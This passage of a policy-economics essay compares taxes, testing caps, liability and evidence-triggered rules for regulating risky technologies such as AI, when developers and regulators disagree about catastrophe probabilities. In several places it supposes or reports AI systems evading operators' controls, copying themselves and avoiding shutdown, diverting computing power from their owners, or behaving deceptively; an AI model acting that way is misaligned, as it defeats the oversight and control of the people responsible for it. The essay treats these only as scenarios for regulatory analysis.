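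| Charge per licence | Test by a developer that expects harm of 0.05 | Test by a developer that expects harm of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 households | 10 households |
| 9 | 1 household | 4 households |

No single charge gets both developers to test on four households, so the regulator has to compromise based on how common it thinks each belief is. Guerreiro and colleagues also place the problem at the testing stage in the March 2025 version of their paper, concluding that advance taxes can align incentives in the long run but "may induce excessive experimentation in the short run".

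### Limited testing followed by approval

The paper's preferred policy drops the tax. In the first period, the regulator either allows a full release or caps the number of users at the planner's preferred test size. In the second, it looks at the result and either approves the algorithm or orders the developer to withdraw it. A cap can't make a developer sell more than it wants to, but every developer in the model wants to sell at least as much as the planner would, because each is at least as optimistic as the planner and bears less of the harm. Under a cap, they therefore all sell exactly the permitted number, and the regulator reaches the planner's optimum without needing to know the developers' beliefs.

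The next table shows society's total gains over both periods under each of four policies, when the developer expects harm of 0.001. The first total uses the planner's belief, and the second uses the developer's.

| Policy | Users in the first period | Total gain by the planner's belief | Total gain by the developer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 100 | −810 | +180 |
| Tax on realised harm | 100 | −355 | +189 |
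| Advance charge of 5 per licence | 10 | +10 | +108 |
| Capped test, then approval | 4 | +15 | +65 |

The capped test is the best of the four policies under the planner's belief and the worst under the developer's. Guerreiro and colleagues call it the social optimum because they evaluate welfare with the planner's beliefs. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's belief to use the cap, because the cap gives that belief no influence. If the developer is right, nearly everyone goes without a useful product for a period. There is also a 38% chance that such a small test shows nothing, in which case the regulator keeps a harmless algorithm off the market in the second period too.

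The table also shows that a tax can do almost as well as the cap. Judged by the planner's belief, moving from no regulation to a charge of 5 improves welfare by about 820, and replacing that charge with the cap adds only 6 more. The results would differ with other numbers, but a tax that falls short of the optimum may still be far better than no regulation.

A tax can match the cap if its rate can jump. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a tax that is zero if the developer sells exactly the planner's number of licences and confiscates its gains if it sells any other number. Every developer then complies, whatever it believes. The testing rule works the same way. A charge of more than $10 billion for an untested release would make the developer test even if it thought catastrophe impossible, because testing would be cheaper. The choice between a tax and a limit therefore matters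 less than whether the developer's belief can still affect the decision.

Testing and approval also produce the planner's optimum in an extension of the model where households overlook the ways in which the algorithm harms its own users, for instance by weakening their memory or exploiting their lack of self-control. Households then pay more for the algorithm, so the developer has less reason to hold it back, and the unregulated outcome is worse than in the original model.

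The assumption that harm grows with the number of users is harder to relax. It means that a test on four households does 4% of the harm of a full release, so the planner always wants some test, however dangerous the algorithm. That is reasonable for fraud or misinformation, but not for a pathogen that could escape from one laboratory or an AI system that could cause a disaster from a single copy. For such risks, a limited release may carry most of the danger of a full one, and the regulator would need a test that doesn't involve releasing the technology. The model also leaves out fixed costs of testing. The paper notes that with these costs, some algorithms would be neither tested nor released.

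### When the developer can't pay

Damages deter a developer only up to the amount it can pay. If the developer in the testing rule owns only the $100 billion it already stands to lose, making it liable for the public's $900 billion loss would not change its decision to refuse the tests, even if it accepted the regulator's 5% estimate of the risk.

Guerreiro and colleagues study this problem by assuming the tax in each period can't exceed the developer's revenue. They give everyone the same belief to separate the problem from disagreement. In the example, a harmful licence does a total of 10 in damage to the 100 households, but the developer earned only 1 from selling it. If the developer shared the planner's belief, it would expect to pay 0.5 in tax and suffer harm of 0.05 itself. It would therefore expect to gain 0.45 on each licence and would sell to everyone, while agreeing that each licence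 has an expected net loss to society of 4.05.

A tax set in advance works better. In the second period, the tax exceeds the developer's revenue only when the planner would also want the algorithm withdrawn. Taking all the revenue is then enough, because the developer gains nothing by selling. In the first period, however, a developer that loses all its revenue to the tax still wants the information from a test. It tests on too many households because the tax can't make it pay for the rest of the harm. The developer also couldn't pay the full charges of 5 and 9 in the earlier table, since the licence sells for only 1. Testing followed by approval still works, because it doesn't depend on the developer having money.

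The regulator could also require the developer to insure against the full damage before release. This replaces the developer's belief about the risk with the insurer's. If insurers charged the expected cost of covering the public's $900 billion loss, and charged nothing for a tested product, the developer would run the $10 billion tests whenever insurers put the risk above 1.1%. But insurers might all refuse to cover so large a loss. The requirement would then amount to a ban, which the regulator would have imposed without assessing the risk.

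### Would the developer's own belief support a ban?

Some releases can't be reversed. In the model, the second period then doesn't matter, and a test is useless because it can't inform a later decision. Under the planner's belief, the best policy is to allow every algorithm for which *v* ≥ (*N* + χ)*h*_s and forbid the rest.

Guerreiro and colleagues don't evaluate such a ban using the developer's belief. We can do so with the same 100 households, full exposure and licence value of 1. The planner again expects harm of 0.05 and bans the release.

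| Harm the developer expects | Developer's gain per licence | Society's gain per licence, by the developer's belief | Does the ban pass under both beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +0.95 | −4.05 | Yes |
| 0.02 | +0.98 | −1.02 | Yes |
| 0.001 | +0.999 | +0.90 | No |

In all three cases the developer would release the algorithm if it could. But a developer that expects harm of 0.05 would, by its own estimate, cause society a net loss of 4.05 per licence. It would release anyway because other people bear almost all of the harm. The same is true of any developer that expects harm between about 0.0099 and 1, and for these developers the ban passes the belief-neutral criterion. A developer that expects harm of 0.001 believes each licence brings society a net gain of about 0.9, so whether the ban benefits society depends on which side is right about the harm.

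If the developer could pay in full for any harm, it would release the algorithm only if it believed that society would gain. Full liability would therefore stop the first two releases in the table and allow the third. The only additional releases a ban would prevent are those the developer sincerely considers good for society. Disagreement makes a ban more effective than liability by the planner's belief, but it gives the developer no reason to agree. A better argument to put to the developer is that its ability to pay is limited, which weakens liability under everybody's belief.

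The developer in the original testing dispute belongs with the third case because it put the risk at 0.1%, below the break-even probability of 1%. If it had put the risk at 2%, it would still have resisted the tests, but full liability would have changed its mind, provided it could pay.

### What the developer knows and what it merely believes

The standard argument for taxes is that they use a firm's private knowledge. Suppose the regulator thinks the tests cost $10 billion, but the developer knows they would cost $70 billion. The tests are worth only $50 billion to society at the regulator's 5% estimate, so ordering them would waste $20 billion. If the regulator instead charged $45 billion for an untested release, which is the harm it expects the public to suffer, the developer could pay and skip the tests.

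Martin Weitzman worked out when this flexibility is worth having in his 1974 article *Prices vs. Quantities*. Suppose a regulator wants a firm to cut its pollution. The firm's marginal cost, the cost of cutting one more unit, rises by *c* with each unit. The benefit of one more unit falls by *b*. The regulator can order a fixed cut or pay the firm a fixed price for each unit it cuts. The firm's marginal cost may turn out higher or lower than the regulator expected, by an amount with an average of zero and a variance of σ². If it is higher by *a*, a firm that faces a price will cut *a*/*c* fewer units, while a firm under orders will cut the same amount as before. With straight-line costs and benefits, the set-up that Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, uses to teach the argument, the average advantage of the price over the order is

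σ²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*².

The price is better if *c* is greater than *b*. If the benefit falls off more steeply than the cost rises, the firm's adjustments do more harm than good, and the order is better. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) extended the analysis to governments whose pollution affects one another, and found that each government can still choose its instrument by the same rule when their uncertainties are independent.

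The result changes if the shift *a* is only a difference of opinion. Suppose the firm thinks that cutting pollution is more expensive than the regulator does, and the regulator is sure that the firm is wrong. The firm responds to the price just as before, but by the regulator's belief its response no longer saves any real cost. The average advantage of the price becomes

−σ²(*c* + *b*) / 2*c*²,

which is always negative. If *c* is 1, *b* is 0.5 and *a* is equally likely to be +2 or −2, the price gains 1 on average when the firm has real knowledge and loses 3 when it is merely mistaken. The choice of instrument therefore depends on whether the regulator regards the firm's opinion as knowledge or as error. Jean-Jacques Laffont had analysed a related case in 1977. As Guerreiro and colleagues describe it, his firm and planner have different expectations, and a price works as an incentive only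 if it corrects for the difference. Their own model adds that testing today affects decisions tomorrow, so the price must also correct for how each side values the test.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) is more favourable to taxes and liability, mainly because everyone in its model starts with the same belief. Scientists and firms choose between two technologies, either of which may be harmful, and society learns about the harm only by using them. Gans proves that a tax equal to the expected harm leads to the best outcome, given an assumption that removes a separate distortion in how scientists choose projects.

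Gans also shows how a ban can discourage improvements to a technology. Suppose the current version produces benefits of 10 and harm of 15, while an improved version would produce benefits of 20 and the same harm. A tax of 15 would stop people from using the current version but leave scientists a reason to improve it. A ban on using the technology would remove that reason. Banning only research would be even worse, because people could keep using the harmful current version.

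Gans argues that regulators may find it hard to tax a technology before they have evidence of harm. Liability can affect a firm's decisions before then, because the firm takes into account what it might have to pay later. He finds that liability does better than advance restrictions in many of his scenarios, but this advantage depends on the firm and the regulator agreeing on the chance of harm. If a firm thinks there is a 10% chance of causing a harm of 15, it expects to pay 1.5, while a regulator who thinks the chance is 50% would want the firm to act as if the cost were 7.5.

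Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, derive a limit on quantity in a different way. Their developer and regulator also share a starting belief, but the developer learns privately as it develops the technology, and development can't be undone. The regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly, so it looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer learns. Given the same belief, the developer always wants to develop the technology at least as far as the regulator does, perhaps because it doesn't bear all the harm.

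The best policy is a fixed fee plus a hard limit on development. The fee doesn't rise as development proceeds, so it doesn't affect when the developer stops. If bad news makes the developer want to stop before the limit, the regulator would want that too, because it is more cautious. But if the developer wants to go past the limit, the regulator can't tell whether the developer has learned that the technology is very safe or is just optimistic enough to take a risk that the regulator would refuse. The limit therefore applies even when the developer's news is good.

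No policy can guarantee the regulator more than the largest joint gain available under the two sides' shared starting belief, because the developer might learn nothing, and then the regulator can't get more than that. If the limit is set at the level that produces this gain and the fee takes the developer's share of it, the regulator receives exactly that amount when the developer learns nothing. If the developer does learn something, it still takes part, and it stops early only when that suits the regulator as well. Learning therefore can't make the result worse for the regulator, so the policy achieves the best possible guarantee.

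A tax that rises steadily with development offers no such protection. In the worst case, the developer learns nothing at first, and then each stretch without a disaster makes it slightly more confident, just enough to keep it developing but not enough to satisfy the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator's losses can then be unlimited. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because for a long time the only evidence is that no accident has happened.

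The two arguments for a limit address different kinds of disagreement. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer has a different opinion from the regulator but no secret evidence, while Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the two agree until the developer receives secret evidence. A regulator often can't tell which situation it is in, so it is reassuring that a limit does well in both. In the first model, the regulator would ignore the developer's confidence even if it could observe that confidence perfectly, but in the second it would raise the limit if the developer could prove what it had learned.

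Charges can also have effects that neither model includes. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) studies an economy in which AI systems may divert computing power from their owners' work, which increases the risk of a loss to everyone. In the paper's two-sector example, a small charge on AI capacity in one sector improves welfare, while a charge in the other reduces it. More capacity in one sector can raise the price of the other sector's product enough to keep that other sector's AI systems doing useful work. A regulator that taxed both sectors alike might undo part of this effect.

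### When liability does better

Guerreiro and colleagues recommend damages over testing and approval when developers know much more than the regulator, the two sides largely agree about the risk, and courts can enforce payment. Suppose the regulator in the testing dispute put the risk at 0.5% and saw no need for tests, but the developer had private evidence that pointed to 8%. The developer's own $100 billion stake would justify spending only $8 billion on tests, which cost $10 billion. If it were also liable for the public's losses, and could pay at least another $25 billion, it would run the tests even though a rule based on the regulator's belief would not require them.

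Liability also depends on someone being able to prove who caused the harm. A court may be able to trace a car crash to a software fault, but it would have more trouble deciding how much one company's algorithm contributed to political polarisation. Guerreiro and colleagues cite such difficulties as a reason to intervene before release. The same reasoning applies to a catastrophe that would leave no working courts.

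Firms may have their own reasons to avoid smaller errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models companies that compete using the same supplier's language model and lose money when the model makes mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice. Competition leads these companies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little because it doesn't receive the full benefit of that spending. A minimum safety standard raises spending, but a strict one might drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis excludes catastrophic risks.

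Guerreiro and colleagues use their model to interpret how Europe and the United States regulate AI. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses and provides for supervised trials before full release, known as regulatory sandboxes. They think this approach suits a world in which developers and regulators disagree deeply about the risks. The United States has relied more on lawsuits and existing consumer law, which would make sense if developers were better informed. Neither has shown that its assumption is correct. More than 50 financial regulators have also adopted sandboxes since Britain introduced one in 2015, but their experience may not carry over to AI, because a failed payment app is much easier to withdraw than a technology that has already caused a catastrophe.

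A regulator can combine instruments. Another version of the paper by Guerreiro and colleagues, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, recommends mandatory testing together with liability. According to its abstract, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to reach the social optimum, but testing with liability comes close when tests are cheap, even if developers can't pay for all the damage. The two versions recommend different policies, which is a reason for caution about applying either one directly.

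Combining the testing rule with liability would require the developer to test regardless of its beliefs, and give it a reason to take the tests seriously and report what it finds. A developer that puts the risk at 0.1% would also have little reason to fight liability, since it would expect full responsibility for the public's losses to cost only $0.9 billion. It might even offer to accept liability if the regulator dropped the tests, which would cost it $9.9 billion. The regulator would consider this a bad exchange. The developer would still release without testing, the risk would stay at what the regulator believes is 5%, and after a catastrophe the public would have a $900 billion claim against a company that probably couldn't pay it.

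## Can rules triggered by evidence reduce the conflict?

The developer and the regulator can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and still agree about what would be a bad sign. Suppose both are certain that the technology would give a warning before it could cause a catastrophe, for example by evading its operators' controls in a laboratory trial. Both also think a warning would lead to catastrophe 10% of the time if nobody ran such trials. They disagree only about the chance of a warning, which the developer puts at 1% and the regulator at 50%, so their overall probabilities of catastrophe are still 0.1% and 5%.

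A trigger rule would require the $10 billion tests only after a warning. If *w* is the probability of a warning, the rule's value to society in billions of dollars is

*w* × (0.1 × 1,000 − 10) = 90*w*.

| Rule | Value by the developer's belief | Value by the regulator's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Tests required at once | −$9bn | +$40bn |
| Tests required only after a warning | +$0.9bn | +$45bn |

The trigger rule has a positive expected value whenever the probability of a warning is above zero, so it passes under every mixture of the two beliefs. Even the regulator prefers it to immediate tests, because half the time no warning will come and society will save $10 billion.

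The developer also has little reason to oppose the rule. After a warning, the tests would cost it $10 billion and reduce its own expected losses by $10 billion. It would therefore break even however likely it thought a warning was, and the public would get all of the net gain.

### What the parties must agree on

The trigger rule can pass even if the parties disagree about what a warning means. If *q* is the probability of catastrophe after a warning, the rule is worth *w*(1,000*q* − 10), which is positive whenever *q* is above 1%. The rule would therefore pass if the developer put *q* at 2% and the regulator put it at 20%. But if the developer thought that most warnings were quirks of the laboratory and put *q* at 0.5%, it would expect society to lose $5 billion each time a warning set off the tests, and the criterion would be inconclusive.

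The warning must also come early enough for the tests to prevent the catastrophe. If a fraction *t* of warnings do, the rule is worth *w*(100*t* − 10), so its benefits exceed its costs if more than 10% of warnings come in time. But the regulator values immediate tests at $40 billion, and the trigger rule beats that only if more than 90% of warnings come in time. Between 10% and 90%, the two sides would agree that the trigger rule was better than no rule but disagree about whether to require immediate tests instead.

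Someone also has to look for the warning and report it. A developer that put *q* at 8% would expect to lose $2 billion whenever the rule took effect, so it would rather not find anything. It could run fewer trials, stop them early, or argue that an alarming result didn't quite fit the definition. If it hid more than about 11% of warnings, the regulator would again do better with immediate tests. A regulator that had wanted immediate tests all along might be tempted to treat any odd result as a warning. The parties can reduce both problems by writing down the trigger before anyone sees the results and having an outside evaluator run the trials.

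It is harder to make sure that the rule still applies when the warning comes. When the developer agrees to the trigger rule, it expects to spend only $0.1 billion (1% of $10 billion), but after a warning it owes the full $10 billion. The developers who make such a promise most readily may be the ones who never expected to keep it, so a voluntary promise is much less reliable than a law, or a deposit of more than $10 billion that the developer forfeits if it refuses to test.

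### Catastrophes that come without warning

Now suppose the parties think half of all catastrophes would come without a warning. They keep their overall risk estimates of 0.1% and 5%, and they still put the risk after a warning at 10%, so the chance of a warning must be 0.5% for the developer and 25% for the regulator. The trigger rule still passes, but its value falls by half, to $0.45 billion by the developer's belief and $22.5 billion by the regulator's.

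The original dispute also returns if there has been no warning. The regulator still thinks the risk is about 3.3%, well above the break-even probability of 1%. Replacing the trigger rule with immediate tests would gain society $17.5 billion by the regulator's estimate and lose it $9.45 billion by the developer's. An assessor can recommend the trigger rule as a minimum in this case, but shouldn't present it as a resolution of the dispute. A developer might well offer to accept the rule if the regulator gives up on immediate tests, which would be a bad bargain by the regulator's estimate.

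### If-then commitments in AI policy

Trigger rules became popular in AI policy as "if-then commitments." Holden Karnofsky (2024) described these as commitments to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model has a certain capability, and to delay deployment if the safeguards aren't ready. For example, a company might promise that if a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, it would not release the model until it could reliably block requests for such help.

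Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the idea, judged that even the most powerful models could not yet pose catastrophic risks to international security, but warned that capabilities might change quickly and unpredictably. It presented if-then commitments as a way to prepare without slowing the technology unnecessarily. These commitments should appeal to both sides for the same reason as the trigger rule. Someone who doubts that the dangerous capability will ever appear expects them to impose no burden, while someone who expects it soon gets the safeguards when they matter.

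A company can easily withdraw a promise of this kind. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

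Competition changes the calculation. Suppose a rival that had made no promise would cause half of the catastrophes anyway. After a warning, the tests would still be worth $40 billion to society, but they would save the developer only $5 billion in damage and cost it $10 billion, plus any sales it lost to the rival. A developer could therefore abandon its commitment without changing its mind about the risk. This is a good argument for applying a trigger to every competitor by law, but a weaker one for rejecting triggers altogether.

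Vague triggers cause a different problem. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines the if-then commitments people might have written in 2020. One trigger is AI whose behaviour looks deceptive or misaligned, or that pretends to share its developers' aims. The post argues that models have since met or nearly met every trigger on its list, and that companies should therefore pause.

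Nobody signed that list, and triggers are easy to choose with hindsight. A company could reply that the behaviour looked less alarming once researchers had studied examples of it. That reply may be correct, since people should revise *q* as they learn more. But a company that has just met a trigger has an obvious motive to decide that the trigger meant less than everybody thought. The parties would do better to agree beforehand on what evidence could lower *q* and who would judge it.

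### Learning by waiting

A trigger rule lets the technology spread until something goes wrong. If its spread is hard to reverse, it may be better to adopt it slowly, so that there is less to undo when a warning comes. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a faster-growing new one. The new technology may lead to a disaster, meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back.

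Let *Q*ₒ and *Q*ₙ be a sector's output with the old and new technologies, *g*ₒ and *g*ₙ their growth rates, and ρ the rate at which society discounts the future. A disaster would do damage of δ times the new technology's output in each period. Society puts the probability that a disaster is coming at μ. If one is coming, it arrives at a yearly rate of λ, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. In the simplest version, the sector should switch once

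*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − 1)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ].

The left side is what society gains by using the new technology now. The right side is the chance that a disaster strikes now and traps the sector, multiplied by what society would lose in the future. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so the sectors that could do the least damage switch early and the others follow.

In their numerical example, the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and a disaster causes damage worth one to five times a sector's output. The chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, the average wait for it is 20 years, and half the sectors that have switched would be stuck with the new technology. Their formula gives the following path.

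| Years without a disaster | Probability that one is still coming | Share of sectors that should have switched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage grows with the technology's power, while most of the benefit of rapid growth lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses little of it. This result applies when the damage exceeds what the technology produces. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

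Private firms in the model adopt the technology too quickly because they ignore part of the damage it could do. The government can correct this by taxing use of the technology at a separate rate for each sector. The right tax responds to evidence, falling as years pass without a disaster, but it also rises as the technology becomes more powerful. It eventually disappears only if λ is greater than the technology's growth rate. A single rate for all sectors can't always correct the problem, because the sector that could do the most social damage may be the one where firms have least to lose. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. The government can instead bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman show that if every firm ignores part of the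 damage, some policy of this kind is always better than leaving firms alone.

Everyone in the model holds the same belief, so it doesn't show how waiting would affect a dispute, but we can work this out from the same figures. Suppose a developer starts at 1% and a regulator at 20%. Each year without a disaster multiplies both parties' odds by about 0.95, so the regulator would need about 64 such years to reach the developer's starting figure. Waiting would therefore resolve the disagreement very slowly, though it may still be a good way to limit damage.

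### Learning by use

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people may gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. Marginal Revolution's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), a blog post responding to an earlier version of their paper, welcomed the analysis but objected that early adoption may help people learn, especially if it is selective. It added that the case for moving quickly is stronger if rival nations have worse values.

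Joshua Gans (2025) models the point about learning formally in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*. If regulators can discover harms only through real-world use, this generally favours faster adoption, because the harms emerge sooner and regulators can react to them. The case is stronger if society can reverse the adoption. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, describes this as reversing the precautionary argument.

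A small example shows why the source of the information matters. Suppose a technology produces benefits of 10 a year, and there is a 40% chance that it also does harm of 30 a year. Using it for a year loses 2 on average. If a year of laboratory work would reveal whether it is harmful, society should wait, and then use it only if it is safe, which is worth 6 a year on average. But if only a year of use can reveal whether it is harmful, society learns nothing by waiting. It should accept an average loss of 2 in the first year to gain an average of 6 in every later one. If society could never withdraw the technology, it would lose 2 on average every year and should not start.

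This reasoning suits harms that are fairly frequent, limited and reversible, such as bad advice from a chatbot. It doesn't suit the catastrophe in the testing rule, because experience would settle that dispute far too slowly or only after far too much harm. Use could still reveal milder faults that serve as warnings. In that case the two approaches can work together, with early use confined to places where a fault would do little damage. Acemoglu and Lensman list experiments in a few sectors as a subject for future work, along with the possibility that early adoption increases the risk.

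### Does evidence bring beliefs together?

In the example that opened this section, the warning would settle the whole dispute. If it came, both parties would put the risk at 10%, and if it didn't, both would put it at zero. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an experiment to look for real questions with this property, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, and the other two were experts in the field. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other well-informed researchers, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

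The participants spent eight weeks reading, debating online and holding video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They forecast the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them gave the growing response from policymakers and the public as their reason, and only one clearly credited a better understanding of the arguments.

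Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could state the other's best arguments roughly as the other would have. But the sample was small and the organisers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a typical developer and regulator would respond to such a debate.

The groups also suggested about 250 questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The most promising was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This resembles the warning in our example, but the answers were very different.

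| | Chance of a warning | Risk of catastrophe after a warning | Risk without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the example | 1% | 10% | 0% |
| Regulator in the example | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Median sceptic | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 25% | 22.8% |

Each median is calculated separately, so the figures in the same row may come from different people. The groups disagreed about both whether the warning would come and what it would mean, and the concerned group thought the risk would be nearly as high without it. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that learning whether the warning came would remove only about 5% of the disagreement between a typical pair. The sceptics would become ten times more worried if it came, but both groups thought that unlikely, so most of the reduction would come from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried if it didn't.

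More dramatic warnings were no easier to interpret. Participants considered a scenario in which AI killed people in two separate events, the later one worse. In ten-minute forecasts, the median concerned participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. In longer forecasts on a more carefully worded version, the median was 17%, lower than the group's median forecast if the events did not happen. This may be because participants who thought longer gave more weight to how society would react. A regulator who based a trigger on such events could not assume that even the people most worried about AI would interpret them the same way.

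For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the sceptics and well-known alignment researchers for the concerned group. If three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median forecast in the concerned group would drop to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Learning whether the American government would require testing before release made no difference to the median member of either group.

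Researchers in other fields have had somewhat better results from working with their opponents. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported some change of belief, 24% none, and 41% said it was complicated. These scholars could often run an experiment together to see who was right. Nobody can test forecasts for 2100 that way, and much of the dispute about AI seems to be about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a drastic fall in population or very low well-being.

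The two sides may not need to agree on the probability, though. One sceptic in the experiment thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. Both figures were above that person's break-even probability, so they needed no further evidence about the risk to choose the policy.

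## How do official assessments handle disputed catastrophe probabilities?

Government assessors often avoid settling on a probability for harms they can't predict. They calculate a rule's break-even probability, at which its expected benefits equal its costs, and leave officials to judge whether the harm is that likely.

### The American guidance

An American federal agency can generally adopt a major rule only if it has good reason to think that the benefits justify the costs. The White House's Office of Management and Budget explains how to compare them in Circular A-4, which it issued in 2003 and replaced with a longer version in November 2023. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4*, the new version was to cover proposed rules from March 2024 and the remaining final rules from January 2025. The Trump administration rescinded it in January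 2025 and restored the 2003 text. That text still appears to be in force, because the memoranda that the White House lists for February to June 2026 include none on the circular. Agencies still have to carry out this cost-benefit analysis. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, reports a proposal by two tax-law specialists to exempt tax rules from it.

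Under the 2003 text, an agency should give its best estimate of a rule's benefits and costs and show how uncertain that estimate is. If the rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, the agency should also estimate the probabilities of different outcomes, and it can ask experts for probabilities where data are lacking. When this is impossible, for instance because the few available studies reach very different results, the agency may describe separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is, and add any information that might help readers judge between them.

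An agency could follow this advice for the testing rule by reporting a loss of $9 billion in one scenario and a gain of $40 billion in another. That would be an honest account of the dispute, but an official would still have to choose between the scenarios because the circular contains no formula for weighting experts who disagree.

GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) compared the 2003 text with the draft of its replacement and found expanded guidance on uncertainty. For a distant catastrophe, though, a change in the discount rate, the yearly rate at which an assessor reduces the value of future costs and benefits, might have mattered more. The 2003 text uses rates of 3% and 7%, and the 2023 version used 2%. If the catastrophe in the testing dispute would strike 30 years from now, $1,000 billion of damage counts as about $131 billion today at a 7% rate. The break-even probability then rises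 from 1% to 7.6%, and the tests cost more than their expected benefit even by the regulator's estimate. At 3% the break-even probability is 2.4%, and at 2% it is 1.8%.

An agency can also decline to put a figure on a benefit. Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped giving a money value to the health benefits of reducing some air pollution. The agency argued that such values had conveyed more certainty than the evidence justified. Critics accused it of valuing human life at zero. The change doesn't necessarily decide whether an air-pollution rule goes ahead, because the Clean Air Act directs the agency to set its standards without weighing industry's costs against the money value of better health. But in an ordinary cost-benefit assessment, leaving out an uncertain benefit while reporting the cost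 helps whoever opposes the rule.

The Transportation Department has given itself more discretion. Under an April 2026 rule described in National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement* (2026), its agencies can skip the cost-benefit analysis if they explain why the need for safety makes it unnecessary, and they can adopt a rule that fails the analysis if they explain why. But for every significant new regulation, they must identify at least ten existing burdens to revoke, no matter how large the risk it addresses.

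### The European guidance

The European Commission's *Better regulation* page lists guidelines from November 2021 and a toolbox of more detailed methods from December 2025. Both were current at the end of August 2026, although the Commission plans to revise them gradually as part of a drive to simplify EU law. Officials preparing an important proposal compare several options, quantify their effects where practical, and check how much the result depends on uncertain assumptions. If they can't put a money value on the benefits, they can compare what each option costs for a given effect, or score the options on several criteria.

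EU law also recognises the precautionary principle, which allows officials to act before the science is settled. In 2000, the Commission set out conditions for using it. Precautionary measures should be proportionate to the level of protection sought, consistent with those taken in similar cases, and open to revision as evidence arrives. Officials should also examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. These conditions make the principle less extreme than worst-case choice. A European official could use it to justify some action on the testing dispute, but would still need to judge how large the risk is to decide whether $10 billion was proportionate.

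### How many attacks must a body scanner prevent?

American homeland-security rules show how agencies use break-even analysis when they can't estimate a probability. In 2008 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began installing airport body scanners, which can detect non-metallic explosives that a metal detector would miss. In 2011 a court ordered TSA to put the policy through the usual rulemaking process, which includes public comment.

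A comment from the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, criticised TSA's subsequent proposal for relying on anecdotes and references to classified reports. It said TSA had not estimated how much the scanners reduced the probability of a successful attack, or even done a break-even analysis. TSA added a break-even analysis to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016).

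TSA first estimated the loss if a bomber destroyed a passenger plane. It assumed that everyone on board would die and valued each death at $9.1 million, the Transportation Department's value of a statistical life. For example, if each of 100,000 people would pay $90 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $9 million to prevent one expected death. TSA then added the cost of replacing the aircraft and of the emergency response. Finally, it divided the total by the scanners' annual cost, $204.57 million, to find how often the scanners would have to prevent such an attack to break even.

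| Aircraft | Loss from one attack | Scanners must prevent one attack every | Average attacks prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | $4,811m | 23.5 years | 0.04 |
| Boeing 777-200 | $2,791m | 13.6 years | 0.07 |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1,434m | 7.0 years | 0.14 |
| Airbus A320 | $1,305m | 6.4 years | 0.16 |
| Boeing 737-700 | $1,075m | 5.25 years | 0.19 |

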